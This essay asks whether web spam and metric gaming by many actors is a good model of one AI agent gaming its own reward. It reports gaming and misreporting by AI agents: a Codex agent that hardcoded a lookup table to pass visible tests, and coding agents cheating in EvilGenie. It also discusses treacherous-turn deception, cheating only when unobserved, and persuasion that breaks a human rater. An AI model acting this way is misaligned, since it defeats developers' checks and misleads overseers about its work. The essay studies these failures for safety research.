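# Whether the gaming of metrics by many outside actors is a good model of one capable AI agent gaming its own reward

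## The two cases and the terms for comparing them

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people use it for control. A measure may track something valuable until rankings or rewards depend on it, and then stop tracking it. The economist Charles Goodhart stated the law in 1975, in a paper on British monetary policy, and writers on public policy, web search and machine learning have since applied it more widely.

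Spammers, search engine optimizers and click farms exploit the signals that ranking systems use to order web pages, videos and products. AI agents, which are programs that use a language model and tools such as a code editor to carry out long tasks, sometimes exploit the tests and scores that developers use to judge the agents' work. Search companies have fought spam for decades. If a single AI agent games its score in much the same way, developers can use the search companies' experience to predict what the agent will do and which defences will work, but that experience could mislead them if the resemblance is superficial.

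### A stuffed page and a hollow compiler

A search engine is meant to rank the most useful pages first. It cannot measure usefulness directly, so it relies on signals that tend to go with it, such as whether the words of the query appear on the page. Google's spam policies for web search define keyword stuffing as filling a page with keywords or numbers to try to manipulate rankings. Examples include a block of text listing the cities a page's owner wants it to rank for, and a paragraph on app store credit that repeats the same phrase until it reads like nonsense. Such text adds nothing for a visitor. Google looks for it with automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers, and may rank the offending site lower or remove it from the results.

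The coding case comes from *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of thirty large programming tasks for coding agents. Each task has a written specification, a suite of tests that the agent can see and run, and a second suite that it never sees. The visible tests check features one at a time. The hidden tests combine those features, as a real user would, but require nothing beyond the specification. When the task was to write a compiler for the C programming language, OpenAI's Codex agent at one point ran the visible test programs through a compiler already installed on the machine and stored the results in a 2,900-line lookup table. The program it delivered recognised each test program and reproduced the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

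| | Keyword stuffing | Lookup-table compiler |
|---|---|---|
| True goal (what the designer wants) | Useful search results | A working C compiler |
| Proxy (the measurable stand-in) | Words that match the query, among other signals | Share of visible tests passed |
| Evaluator (whatever computes the proxy and acts on it) | The ranking system, with spam filters and human reviewers behind it | The visible tests, and the search program that acts on their scores |
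| Who is optimizing | Many site owners, each for their own traffic | A coding agent and the search program around it |

Both are exploits, meaning ways to raise the proxy without a matching gain in the true goal. The bottom row needs some care, though, because each case also involves a system that selects for high scores. Site owners are outside gamers, separate actors who work on a deployed system from outside it and for their own ends. But the search engine is optimizing too, since it picks out the pages that score highest. In the compiler case, the agent worked inside an outer search program called AIDE, which repeatedly asks for new versions and builds on the best-scoring one so far. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The agent also wrote the lookup table, but it was AIDE that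 chose the table over the compiler, because the table scored higher.

Exploits this blatant were rare in the benchmark. Zhao and colleagues more often found systems such as a database whose commands worked individually but failed in combination. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, which they attributed to optimizing one feature at a time rather than to a deliberate hack. However, in *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) observed explicit cheating by two commercial products, Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Because they built their programming environment to make cheating easy, their result is good evidence that these agents will cheat when it is easy, but weak evidence of how often they do so in ordinary work.

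### Reward and reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that whatever earned more reward becomes more likely. The reward is a proxy whether it comes from a hand-written formula, automatic tests, or a reward model, which is a second network that learns from human judgements to predict which outputs people would prefer.

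The older examples come from simulated robots and games. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies an objective as written but not its intended purpose. In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over instead. In another, a boat in a racing game was rewarded for hitting green blocks along the course, and it went in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Krakovna and colleagues treat reward tampering separately, as cases in which a system alters the reward itself or whatever stores it. Examples would be a program that hijacks the computer holding its score and a route planner that nudges its users towards destinations that are easier to reach.

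Reward hacking generally means that an AI system scores highly on its reward or test by means its designers did not intend. Some definitions are narrower. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026), drawing on earlier formal work, also requires that the true reward fall while the system maximizes the proxy. Under that definition, whether the lookup table counts as reward hacking depends on the starting point. The hidden-test score fell from 43% to zero relative to the earlier genuine compiler, but it probably did not fall relative to the stub code with which the agent began. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) requires only that an agent exploit gaps in its evaluation to score well without genuinely fulfilling the objective. This definition covers the lookup table from any starting point. It is also easier to apply to spam,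 because nobody can say what the ranking would have been without the spammers.

An AI system can be given a proxy to optimize during training or after it. During training, the reward changes the system, so an exploit can become a lasting behavior. After training, the agent works to pass tests or follow instructions that someone gives it, and an exploit may affect only one piece of code. Belenky and colleagues regard the two situations as identical in structure, with the user's prompt taking the place of the reward. The lookup table is an exploit from after training, since Zhao and colleagues only ran existing models.

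### Four Goodhart effects

Garrabrant (2017), in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, argued that Goodhart's law covers at least four different mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, then described them more formally. In their model, a regulator cares about a goal G but can observe only a metric M, and accepts whatever scores above some threshold on M. The regulator could also be a search engine or an AI developer. A Goodhart effect occurs when the statistical relationship between M and G collapses under this kind of selection.

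The regressional effect needs nothing more than noise. Suppose that

M = G + X

where X is random error with no connection to G. An item with a very high M probably has a high G, and it probably has a high X too, so its true value will tend to fall short of its score. If G and X are both normally distributed around zero with the same spread, the expected value of G is exactly half of M. Garrabrant calls this the most benign effect and also the hardest to avoid. Choosing the item with the highest M is still the right choice; the chooser should just expect to be a little disappointed.

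Extremal effects appear when optimization pushes a proxy into a range where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest man on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Similarly, a page that mentions a query term five times is probably about that topic, but a page that mentions it five hundred times probably isn't. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. The proxy may be a simplification that fits well enough in the familiar range, like a straight line through data that curve further out. Alternatively, the world may work differently beyond some point, as when wind speed stops rising with altitude in the usual way above a certain layer of the atmosphere.

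In the causal effect, someone raises the proxy in a way that does not advance the goal. Garrabrant's example is a person who notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball in order to grow. Similarly, a teacher who changes the marks on a test raises the scores without changing what the students learned. Garrabrant distinguishes this effect from the others by noting that it disappears when one only selects cases that already have high scores, because selecting a case does not change how its score came about.

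The adversarial effect involves another agent with its own goal. Once the regulator selects on M, that agent has a reason to make high values of M coincide with what it wants. For example, aspiring professional players who know that scouts look at height might lie about theirs.

The other three effects describe how M and G diverge, while this last one, "adversarial", describes who caused the divergence. Manheim and Garrabrant accept that an adversary may work through any of the other mechanisms. Keyword stuffing, for example, is both adversarial and causal, because a site owner with separate interests adds words to a page without making it more useful. *A Model of Goodhart's Law* (2024) separates the two distinctions. It lists mechanisms under one heading, and under another it classifies failures by whether they came from an honest attempt to optimize the proxy or from an agent who exploits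 it for a different goal.

### The Campbell's law model

Campbell's law, a close relative of Goodhart's, holds that the more a social indicator counts in decisions, the more people will corrupt it. Manheim and Garrabrant model it with two parties, the regulator (R) and an agent (A), each of which has a goal and a metric:

M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A · X

The regulator's metric, M_R, contains its goal plus X, a component unrelated to that goal. The agent sees this metric and then chooses its own, M_A, which is the product of the agent's goal and the same X. The agent selects first, favouring whatever scores high on M_A. The regulator then uses M_R to select from the available options.

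In the search case, G_R is the usefulness of a page, X is its surplus of keywords, and G_A is the money it makes for the spammer. The spammer fills the web with pages that both have surplus keywords and make him money. The search engine keeps pages with a high M_R, and since X is part of M_R, those pages tend to have a high X. The engine therefore selects many of the spammer's profitable pages, even though it has applied its own rule correctly.

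Because M_A is a product, it can be useful to the spammer only when the regulator selects too. Suppose that G_A is unrelated to both X and G_R. Then the covariance between G_A and M_A equals the average of X multiplied by the variance of G_A. If X averages zero over all pages, the covariance is zero, and selecting on M_A alone does not help the spammer. (Manheim and Garrabrant state that the covariance is zero for a normally distributed X with any average, but this holds only when the average is zero.) After the regulator has made its cut, X averages more than zero among the surviving pages, so the covariance is positive. The cut removes most of the pages where X and G_A are both strongly negative, which have a high M_A but are of no use to the spammer.

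An agent can capture a selection process without touching the evaluator or having any say in the final decision. It needs to know about X and have some influence over what comes up for selection. The model doesn't specify the number of agents, so one large spammer could exploit X, as could a thousand small ones who never communicate.

Manheim and Garrabrant add a second group of adversarial cases, which they call Cobra effects, after a possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In these cases, the regulator uses an incentive to change the agent's goal, so that the new goal is the old goal plus M_R. This seems to fit reinforcement learning better than the Campbell model does, because training on a reward is an attempt to build M_R into the agent. If the agent had no old goal, M_R is its only goal, whereas a spammer always has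 a separate goal for which the metric is only a means.

### Whether a single agent counts as adversarial

Authors who use these categories disagree on whether an AI system that games its own score is an adversary. Garrabrant included both human and machine cases from the beginning. In his human case, people learn which metric their employer uses and game it, and he suggests that keeping the metric secret may help. His machine case is the treacherous turn, in which an AI does what its makers want until it is powerful enough to pursue its own aims. Good behaviour in training is the proxy for the true goal, which is permanent good behaviour. A single agent can do this if it has aims of its own. It is much less clear that an agent that memorizes test answers has any aim beyond passing the tests.

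Manheim and Garrabrant tie the adversarial category to situations with multiple actors. The regulator is one of those actors, so a developer and a single AI agent are enough if the agent counts as an actor. If training is simply the developer's search through possible programs for one that scores well, the developer is the only optimizer and the failure is regressional, extremal or causal. If the resulting program has goals and takes account of the developer's metric, there are two optimizers. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of the Campbell-type cases also requires the agent to know that the regulator will select on the metric, so a system that stumbled on an exploit would not qualify. In a follow-up essay, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim describes the categories without an adversary as particularly critical for preventing superhuman AI from arising by accident, so on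 his view an AI failure can be very serious even without an adversary.

Krakovna and Kumar (2019) sort the cases differently in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*. They class specification gaming as extremal, because the circling boat has reached a region where the reward no longer tracks the race. They class reward tampering as causal, because the system acts on something that feeds into the reward by a path that does not involve the true objective. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) makes a similar distinction for coding agents. It lists code specialized to the visible tests separately from changes to the tests themselves, and these would fall under extremal and causal respectively. Krakovna and Kumar were unsure where adversarial effects belong, since an adversary can exploit any difference between the proxy and the true objective. They reserve "adversarial"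 for deceptive alignment, in which training produces a system that has different goals and behaves well to protect them.

More recent papers use "adversarial" more loosely. Belenky and colleagues apply it whenever an optimizer actively exploits the gap between proxy and goal, even if there is only one actor. By this definition, a coding agent that reads the source of its checking program to extract the expected outputs is adversarial, while one that hands in a hollow program is extremal. Belenky and colleagues assign whole classes of behaviour to the effects by judgement and test none of the assignments, so their paper shows how the word's use has changed but gives little reason to adopt the new use. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) also contrasts benign drift with optimization that seeks the gap, and then states that the gap is a property of the proxy and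 not of the optimizer's intent. If that is right, an adversary doesn't affect whether a weakness exists, though it could greatly affect how soon somebody finds it.

Wang and Huang use the name "Campbell" differently from Manheim and Garrabrant, whose Campbell model leaves the evaluator unchanged. Wang and Huang model a single AI system as an agent working for a principal. In their Goodhart regime, the agent shifts effort towards whatever a fixed evaluation covers. In their Campbell regime, it spends effort on making the evaluation itself less effective, for example by producing work that is harder to assess. They present the transition from the first regime to the second as a conjecture.

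The lookup-table compiler would therefore be extremal on Krakovna and Kumar's scheme and arguably adversarial on Belenky's. On Manheim and Garrabrant's, it could be either, depending on what one believes about Codex. A developer cannot use such a changeable label to predict whether anti-spam methods will work on an AI agent. That depends on more concrete differences, such as purpose. Site owners compete with each other for the same few top places, while all the steps of one agent can serve one score. The two sides may also differ in search strength, which covers how many possibilities an optimizer can examine, how varied they are, and how well it builds on what it finds. They also differ in information, since a spammer has to infer the ranking signals from outside, whereas Codex could run the visible tests directly.

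The remaining difference is between selection and planning. Under selection, exploits arise by variation and survive because they score well, whether or not anyone intended them. Planning requires an agent that takes an action because it foresees that the action will raise the proxy. The compiler run seems to have involved some of both. Codex wrote a program that is hard to explain except as a way to pass the visible tests, and AIDE, which had only the scores to go on, kept it because its score was higher (97 versus 53).

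## The view that both are the same failure

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his early warnings about advanced AI, has argued that spammers and a single capable AI break a proxy in the same way. Both search for high scores, and that search also turns up cases where the score is wrong. On this view, it matters little how many are searching or what they want. He made the argument in a comment on Ngo's *Why I'm excited about Debate* (2021), a post on the online forum LessWrong about training AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge.

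### The fall of AltaVista

Suppose that someone in the early days of the web builds a search engine and uses it to look for omelet recipes. A computer cannot easily tell whether a page contains a tasty recipe, but it can easily count how often the page uses the word "omelet". Pages about dogs rarely mention omelets, so the count is a good way to find recipes. Even when nobody is gaming it, the search returns some pages that only quote the saying that you can't make an omelet without breaking eggs, but a user can scroll past those. Yudkowsky describes AltaVista, a leading search engine of the 1990s, as relying on this kind of correlation between a page's words and its content.

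The correlation held among the pages people had already written, but of all the pages they could write, the ones that use "omelet" most often contain little else. At first nobody had a reason to write such a page, so the engine never encountered one. Once many people were searching by keyword, spammers had a reason to add paragraphs of "omelet omelet omelet" to pages selling Viagra. A spammer can consider pages that don't exist yet. These far outnumber the pages on which the keyword count had worked, and they include the ones on which it is most wrong.

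The general history is well supported. Castillo and Davison's survey *Adversarial Web Search* (2010) describes how attempts to exploit the web grew with its popularity and made it harder for search engines to tell honest signals of quality from deceptive ones. Yudkowsky gives no evidence that keyword stuffing in particular brought AltaVista down, but his argument only requires that stuffing made keyword counts much less reliable.

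He finds the same pattern in computer security. In a buffer overflow attack, an attacker sends a program an oversized input that overwrites part of its memory and redirects it to a location the attacker chose. Random inputs might not produce a successful attack before the end of the universe, but someone looking for one can find it. That a program works well on ordinary inputs is therefore weak evidence that it will withstand an attack, as AltaVista's good results on ordinary pages were for its resistance to spam.

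### What the arithmetic shows

Yudkowsky writes v for the true value of an item, u for its score on the proxy, and d for the difference between them:

u = v + d

Choosing the items with the highest u favours high v and high d at the same time. How much of each the chooser gets depends on how widely they vary. If v and d are independent and normally distributed around zero, the expected true value of an item with a given score is

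E[v | u] = u × Var(v) / (Var(v) + Var(d))

With equal variances, the expected v is half of u, as in the regressional effect described in the previous section. If v has a variance of 1 and d has a variance of 10, an item that scores 11 has an expected v of 11 × 1/11 = 1 and an expected d of 10, so most of its score is expected to be error. Only about one item in 2,200 scores that high.

The item is still better than average, since the average v is zero. An item that scored 22 would be even better, with an expected v of 2. In this simple model, searching harder increases the disappointment but never makes the expected result worse. The model does not yet explain how a search engine could end up showing pages worse than a random selection.

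Picking the action with the highest estimated value can lead to a bad choice when the errors are larger for some actions than for others. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives an example with ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. All the estimates are unbiased, but someone who picks the action with the highest one will pick one of the bad five about 90% of the time, because at least one of those five estimates is likely to be far too high.

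The result depends heavily on the number of options. With one action of each kind, the chooser would pick the bad one about 38% of the time and get an average value of about −$1.50, which is better than the −$5 expected from choosing at random. With five of each kind, the average falls to about −$17, much worse than choosing at random, even though the estimates are exactly as accurate as before. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the web. Keyword counts were fairly reliable for ordinary prose but wildly unreliable for pages built out of keywords, and a wider search is more likely to reach those pages.

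The error may also depend on the true value. On a stuffed page, each extra "omelet" takes up space that could have gone to the recipe, so a high d tends to come with a low v. A contributor to *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, another LessWrong discussion, points out that many of the classic Goodhart cases are like this. If v and d keep their variances of 1 and 10 but have a correlation of −0.5, higher scores predict worse items, and the item that scores 11 has an expected v of about −0.8 instead of 1.

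### From spammers to one AI

Yudkowsky then replaces the spammers with a single AI, which he calls the High-Rated Sentence Producer. It produces English sentences, and a human operator rates each one from 1 to 100 by how good and useful it seems. The AI learns to produce sentences that get high ratings.

He assumes that the AI only tries to get the highest rating for its next sentence, which sets aside several other ways such a system could go wrong. The AI doesn't acquire goals of its own, and it doesn't accept low ratings now so that it can seize control of the rating button later. These assumptions strengthen his case, because any failure that remains must come from the rating itself.

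In this setup, the human brain takes the place of the keyword count. Yudkowsky expects people's ability to tell good arguments from bad ones to have evolved roughly in balance with the persuasion they faced from other people. That balance is little evidence of how well they would withstand something that searched much harder for persuasive sentences. He suggests that social media may already be an example, since it may select for ideas that grip people more strongly than anything their ancestors met. If the AI is useful because it gets higher ratings than a human writer could, he infers that it must be searching harder for high ratings than a human does. He concludes that a strong enough search against the rating will very probably "break the brain behind it".

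Extending the argument from many searchers to one seems sound, at least in this model, because u = v + d doesn't depend on how many people or programs produced the items. If one program writes the same ten thousand pages that a thousand spammers would write at ten pages each, the evaluator has the same problem. Malice isn't necessary either. Arbital explains that an AI searching for very large values of u will tend to find cases where u overestimates v, even if it has no wish to make v low.

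The last step is weaker. The same arithmetic allows that an AI could get better ratings than a human by writing better sentences, since selecting for high u also raises v. Whether the improvement is mostly real or mostly error depends on how much error the searched region contains. Yudkowsky's evolutionary account is a reason to expect a lot of error beyond the range of human persuasion, but it doesn't measure the amount.

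Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that no realistic training process yields a model that fully satisfies the objective its developers specified. Approximation, estimation and optimization errors all produce deviations, however well the developers wrote the objective. If so, a trained agent may deviate from what its designers want both because the proxy differs from the true goal and because the agent does not purely pursue the proxy. The second cause, which u = v + d does not describe, could reduce the gaming or add new problems.

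### Google as a small-scale case

In 2010, Alexandros Marinos used web search to illustrate the dangers of AI in a LessWrong essay whose title asked whether Google was "paperclipping" the web. The word comes from a thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips turns everything it can reach into them. Marinos called it "optimization by proxy" when an algorithm replaces a hard-to-measure quality with a property that usually accompanies it and is easy to compute.

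He began with newly hatched herring gulls, which peck at a parent's beak to be fed. The ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen found that the chicks responded much more intensely to a long red stick with painted stripes than to a real gull, because they react to features such as redness, thinness and contrast. This does them little harm in nature, where those features nearly always belong to a parent. Marinos argued that a proxy becomes unreliable when other intelligent actors control some of what the algorithm measures and can profit by changing it.

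His main example is Google's original PageRank algorithm, which treated links from well-linked pages as evidence of a page's quality. The links were good evidence at first because people had made them for reasons unrelated to rankings. When site owners learned that links affected rankings, some built link farms, groups of sites that exist to link to other sites.

Marinos described the damage in terms of Bayes' rule. The probability that a page with many links is good depends partly on how common good pages are, and gaming changes how common they are. Suppose that half of all pages are good, and that 90% of good pages and 10% of bad ones have many links. A page with many links is then good with a probability of 90%. If people publish bad pages until only a tenth of all pages are good, the probability falls to 50%, even though links are no easier to get. If link farms also raise the share of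 bad pages with many links to 50%, the probability falls to about 17%.

He also argued that manipulators have an advantage because they can spend far more human and machine time on improving one page's position than the ranking system can spend on judging that page. One company, Demand Media, chose topics from data on profitable searches, paid writers about $5 an article and expected five articles an hour, or one every twelve minutes. A system that ranks billions of pages can spend far less time than that on each, so its designers can deal only with the most common and recognisable tricks. Marinos granted that the designers have two advantages of their own, the final decision and the element of surprise.

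This imbalance probably carries over to AI in part. A training process may need to score huge numbers of outputs, which pushes developers towards cheap evaluators. But unlike Google, which can't control what spammers spend, the developer of an AI agent usually pays for both the agent's work and the checking, and can choose to spend more on the checking.

A more basic difference between Marinos's argument and Yudkowsky's is what each compares to the AI. Yudkowsky compares the AI to the spammers and its human rater to the search engine. Marinos compares the AI to Google's algorithm, which pursues link counts, and spammers change the web to supply them. His essay is evidence that a system pursuing a flawed proxy can do widespread harm even when it is far less intelligent than a human and experts constantly correct it. The essay is only indirect evidence that a single agent will game its own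 reward as spammers game a ranking, because in his example the spammers do the gaming, not the algorithm.

Alex Flint, replying to Marinos, objected that Google was a poor analogy for a dangerous AI. He argued that Google's bad effects came from design flaws that people could fix, whereas the worry about advanced AI is that people will be unable to outwit or modify it. Marinos answered that he meant the example to show that a supervised system could still cause harm that nobody intended and nobody was sure how to prevent, not to serve as a complete model. That is a reasonable defence of a modest claim, but it does not address the difference Flint pointed out.

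### Searching less

Ofer, a commenter on Ngo's post, disputed one possible reply to Yudkowsky, that an AI doesn't need to search hard enough to break anyone's judgement. According to this reply, a model need only perform at roughly human level, because people could run many copies of it and do very useful things. Ofer answered that getting a neural network to perform at human level in an aligned way may be much harder than getting it to reach the maximum rating by breaking the operator. He quoted an earlier argument of Yudkowsky's that a program able to imitate the Go master Shusaku convincingly would be harder to build than one able to beat him.

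This is a good answer to anyone who hopes to build a faithful copy of a human being, but it is less convincing against a developer who just wants the search to stop early, at a good score instead of the best one. Arbital lists this approach, called mild optimization, as a direct way to attack the problem. It also lists conservative strategies, in which the AI stays close to solutions people have already approved. The entry cautions that a powerful AI could exploit any flaw in the definition of "mild" or "conservative".

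Running many copies creates a further difficulty, because a developer who runs a thousand restrained copies and keeps the highest-scoring output is again searching hard for a high score. In the compiler run described in the previous section, the outer program AIDE similarly kept whichever of Codex's versions scored highest. Still, a developer can limit the number of attempts. A search engine can make spam less profitable, but it cannot limit how many pages spammers try.

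### Strengthening the evaluator

Ngo accepted Yudkowsky's argument and thought it supported debate, the existing research approach that his post recommends. In a debate, each of two AI systems has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Ngo hoped this would let people reliably judge more complex arguments than they could on their own. He agreed that debate would fail at some point, but hoped it would work long enough to help researchers find a better method, though he had no strong intuition about whether this hope was justified. He also argued that an evaluator can prevent a disaster without being right about everything, as long as it is good enough to recognise one.

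Another commenter, William_S, suggested restricting what the AI can submit. He would not expect this kind of reward hacking if the AI could submit only single steps of a mathematical proof and the human judged each step without seeing the earlier ones. Complex proofs can consist of simple steps, so the AI could work on harder problems without making the judge's task harder. He thought it was hard to know whether arguments on other subjects could be broken up in the same way.

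Charlie Steiner was more doubtful. He argued that if human judges have weaknesses, a search for winning arguments will favor arguments that exploit them. People could try to repair those weaknesses, for instance with computer assistance, but then the repairs alone would be producing the alignment, and debate would be only an elaborate search for arguments that judges approve of. Rafael Harth asked whether training on physics or mathematics would help. Steiner replied that even a more objective subject might allow arguments that win by what people would consider cheating.

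The discussion of Google produced similar ideas. Flint pointed out that every ranking system has to infer quality from evidence, so the only way to move beyond a proxy is to collect more and better evidence. Chronos, a Google employee, mentioned records of user activity as one source. In his follow-up, *Beyond Optimization by Proxy*, Marinos accepted that richer proxies would work for a time, but he expected them to drive out amateurs and leave higher profits for the most serious manipulators. He preferred to spread decisions among many people, each with a slightly different standard, so that no single proxy would be worth much effort to game.

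A commenter on that follow-up proposed multiplying several measures together instead of adding them. A page that scores 28, 1 and 1 on three measures and a page that scores 10 on each both total 30, but their products are 28 and 1,000. A manipulator who inflates one measure and neglects the others therefore gains much less. The method cannot help if a single trick inflates all three.

These replies are all consistent with the claim that searching harder puts more strain on the evaluator. They concern how much strain a particular evaluator can take and how far people can raise that limit.

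### How much search is too much

The shared mechanism needs only a proxy with errors and a search wide enough to find them. Both conditions hold for web spam and held in the compiler run. If we take the compiler run's visible tests as u and its hidden tests as v, d was 10 percentage points (53 minus 43) for the genuine compiler and 97 for the lookup table that replaced it.

The arithmetic gives no general rule for when errors of this kind become disastrous. Arbital acknowledges that nobody has yet convincingly stated the exact conditions, and it credits Scott Garrabrant with a counterexample like the simple normal model, in which choosing the highest score remains the best strategy. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* addresses this open problem. It also cites a 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues that, under certain conditions, omitting any term from a reward function makes it possible for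 the expected proxy return to rise while the expected true return falls. That result shows that a harmful outcome is possible, but not that a given agent will reach it.

*Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* separates two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that every misspecified goal would be dangerous at some amount of optimization, which may differ from goal to goal. The second is that a single amount of optimization would be dangerous for every misspecified goal. Yudkowsky's argument about what happens if an AI searches "hard enough" supports something like the first claim. A developer deciding whether to use an agent with a given set of tests needs to know how much search the agent can do before those tests stop being reliable, and the first claim is compatible with almost any answer. In *SpecBench*, the flawed database and the lookup-table compiler both did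 very well on the visible tests, but only the database passed any of the hidden ones. The equation u = v + d can't be used to predict which kind of program an agent will deliver.

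## The views that a single agent is a different problem

The equation u = v + d leaves out who produces the high scores and why, which several writers think matters most. Some expect one capable agent to be a more dangerous opponent than any number of spammers, while others doubt that a trained agent has to be an opponent at all. Another argument is that crowds are the harder problem.

### An opponent that can wait

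A spammer profits from an exploit only when it raises a page's ranking, and each use gives the search engine a chance to detect it. Spammers also compete, so one who finds a weakness in how the engine counts links has no reason to hold it back until it can be combined with a weakness that a rival has found in the spam filter. A single agent that found both could hold them back and use them together. If so, the history of spam makes the AI case look safer than it is, because search engines have mostly faced opponents who had to reveal their exploits to gain from them.

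The clearest example is the treacherous turn from *Goodhart Taxonomy*, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to pursue its own aims. In Garrabrant's model, whatever the AI wants to do with the universe (W) competes for resources with what its designers want. The designers can select only for good behaviour in training, so an AI that understands this has a reason to score as high as it can there, because that brings it closer to W.

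Ordinary tests provide little evidence about whether an agent cheats only when nobody is checking. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that training has produced an agent that cheats, and their tests catch any cheating. An agent that cheats at random on 5% of tasks would pass a hundred tests only about 0.6% of the time, so a hundred clean tests would lower the probability of that kind of agent from 10% to less than 0.1%. An agent that cheats only when nobody is checking would pass every test, so its probability would stay at 10% however many tests the developers ran.

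Garrabrant doubted that keeping the proxy secret, as an employer might, would work as a defence against a superintelligent adversary. His only other idea was to choose a very simple proxy and optimize it so hard that an adversary has no room to add anything. For example, a complicated search for a way to reach Mars might return a plan to build a superintelligence that gets people there and also kills them. A search for the fastest possible way might rule out that plan, because building a superintelligence takes time. He stressed that this was not a good solution, since the fastest trip would probably involve accelerations that people can't survive.

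Companies have already done this kind of planning. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) describes electricity markets in which a program sets production and prices by known criteria. An owner who schedules maintenance on power plants and lines with those criteria in mind can shift prices to its own advantage, as the energy company Enron did. The owner can do this alone if it has some control over the resources available to the program and can predict the program's response.

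The best reply is that the treacherous turn assumes the agent already has W, a lasting aim that its training never rewarded. How an AI came to have such an aim needs explaining, while a spammer's desire for money does not. The agent also has to do good work while it waits, so developers could still benefit from it on any task they can check. Garrabrant's example shows that spam would be a falsely comforting model of an agent with hidden aims, but it doesn't estimate how likely training is to produce such an agent.

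### Aims that come from training

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, questioned the assumption that a trained agent would want to score highly. In "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022), he argued that reward is best understood as something that changes an agent, and that the agent need not value it.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to this, such as recognising trash and moving the arm towards the can, but doesn't automatically give the robot any interest in the button. If the robot later works out that the button changes its future behaviour, it still has no obvious reason to seize the button. It may even have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of clearing up trash.

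One objection is that training selects for high reward and should therefore produce agents that want reward. Turner answered that evolution selected for the spread of genes without producing people who mainly want to spread theirs. He also pointed out that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always comes with it. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training equally favours agents that seek reward, the goal or red objects.

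Turner uses "reward optimizer" to mean an agent that would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. An agent can cheat without meeting this definition. In a later essay, he distinguished pursuing reward for its own sake from finding unintended solutions, such as writing the expected test answers into a program, and said that nearly all the reward hacking people had observed was of the second kind. The lookup-table compiler is therefore compatible with his argument. If training rewards such tables, it strengthens the agent's habit of writing them, whether or not the agent pursues reward for its own sake.

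The evaluator makes the same mistake in either case, but what happens next could be very different. A spammer whose trick stops working will look for another one, because he still wants the traffic. An agent that only has a habit of writing lookup tables has no such reason to look for a new exploit. It might keep writing them after they stop scoring well, or stop once training penalises them. If Turner is right, an agent's exploits should resemble what training has rewarded before, and developers would have a better chance of dealing with them one by one than search engines have had with spam.

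Turner limited his 2022 argument to a family of algorithms that adjust an agent's behaviour directly from reward, without giving it a model of its actions' consequences. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on LessWrong, cites the pseudonymous writer gwern as arguing that reward is in fact the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The usual counterexamples are systems such as the game-playing program AlphaZero, which looks ahead and picks moves it predicts will turn out well. Turner suggested that the key factor is probably how much of a system's computation goes into searching when it acts, which would make his argument weakest for agents that plan the most.

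Turner has also dropped his earlier assumption that an agent would have no information about reward early in its training. A language model has already been trained on text about reward, and about AIs that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning could then strengthen reward-seeking thoughts that are already there. He now considers a reward optimizer more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce one on its own.

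### Wanting the grade or wanting the work

Turner's second essay on the subject, "Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs" (2022, with Garrett Baker), is about agents that do aim for a high rating from their evaluator. An adversarial input is one that someone has found or built to make an evaluator give the wrong answer. Turner and Baker imagine a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well at school, and can choose what he cares about. One version of the boy cares about working hard and behaving well, while the other cares about doing whatever his mother would rate that way.

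At first both boys do their homework. As the second boy gets to know his mother better, he notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher and gives slightly higher ratings to plans that involve the teacher. He starts spending more time near the gym and less on his work. If he became superintelligent, he might find that some strange pattern of scribbles on a blackboard would make her give a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. Even if the first boy were just as clever, he would have no reason to look for such a pattern.

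Turner and Baker agree with Yudkowsky that a strong search for high ratings will find the rater's errors, and that the problem gets worse as the agent considers more options. In a follow-up, Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an agent of similar intelligence. He concluded that developers should stop trying to build agents motivated by high grades. A search company can't do this with spammers, because it can't choose what they want.

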